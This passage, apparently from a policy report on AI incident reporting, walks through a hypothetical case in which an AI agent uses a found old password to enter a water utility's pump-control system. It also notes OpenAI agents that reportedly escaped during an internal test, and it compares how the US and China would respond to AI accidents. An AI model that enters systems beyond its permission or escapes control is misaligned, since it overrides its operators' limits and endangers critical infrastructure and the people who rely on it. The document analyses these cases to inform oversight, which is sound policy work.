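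1. **Before release.** An AI company writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that its new agent is safe enough to release. One of its claims is that the agent will not enter systems without permission.
2. **Discovery.** At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an engineer at the AI company learns that the agent, while fixing a billing fault for the water company, found an old password and used it to enter the system that controls the pumps. It changed nothing, and nobody lost water. The AI company must still report this, because Ortega defines an incident as "any event which weakens a claim" in the safety case.
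3. **Notification.** The AI company has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to call a government agency. It explains what happened, what the effects were and what it has done about them.
4. **Containment.** The agency warns other water companies that use the agent and works with the AI company to cut off the agent's access to pump controls.
5. **Investigation.** Three weeks later, the agency uses its legal powers to obtain the agent's records and test the model. It finds that the agent treats any password it comes across as permission to log in.
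6. **New requirements.** The agency orders every company with a similar agent to test for this fault before release.

The last step could lead to a binding rule after a near miss, even one that frightened nobody. It would also prevent a repeat of what happened at the Davis-Besse reactor, where the manufacturer did not warn its other customers after a near miss.

But the plan would have missed the most important incident of 2026, because it covers only models already available to the public, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Ortega says that companies could in principle write safety cases for internal use too. The 24 hours also start only when a company discovers the problem, and OpenAI was slow to realize that its agents were probably behind the July attack. The plan leaves open-weight models for later work. It also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible,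 because they can violate only the claims they make. Ortega therefore suggests that the agency review each safety case before release.

### The United States and China compared

The same accident would probably take a different course in each country.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days for a presidential order, often years for a law | Days for a halt once leaders know, usually one to four years for a law |
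| Publicity | Companies can delay the news, but victims, reporters and courts can reveal it | The party can suppress the news unless it gets out abroad or online first |
| Blame | The company, the other party or China | Local officials, managers or foreigners |
| Power of companies | They can lobby openly, fund campaigns and sue | They can soften draft rules but cannot openly defy leaders |
| How long change lasts | Laws usually last, but a new president can revoke orders | Laws usually last, but enforcement can fade |

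The two governments can act about equally fast in an emergency. China suspended reactor approvals five days after the Fukushima disaster began, and the Commerce Department restricted Fable three days after its release. But US decisions are easier to reverse. Anthropic's models were available again within weeks, and Biden's AI order did not outlast his presidency, whereas China's ban on inland reactors has lasted more than a decade. No opposition party in China can win an election by promising to repeal a rule. The Communist Party can still relax its own rules, and has done so when the economy was weak.

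The United States is more likely than China to find out about an accident. Hugging Face could announce a break-in to its systems without asking the government for permission, while a Chinese company in the same position might tell only the authorities. But American publicity gives the companies at fault time to argue their case, and they can reach the president directly. Chinese companies have much less protection if the leadership decides to restrict them.

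Each government finds it convenient to blame the other country. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably worries most about an American lab rushing out a model, since it believes it has its own companies under control. American officials cite China as their reason for not slowing down. An accident caused by a Chinese model might therefore alarm Washington without leading it to restrain American companies, and an accident caused by an American model could have the same effect in Beijing.

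American openness may still influence China. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said, either to the think tank's researchers or in public writing, that honestly showing what Americans have observed is "a huge way to influence China". The think tank proposed briefing Chinese officials on the technical details of the Hugging Face attack and answering their questions. This would take few resources, and Chinese regulators had already used the attack as a warning in their own safety framework.
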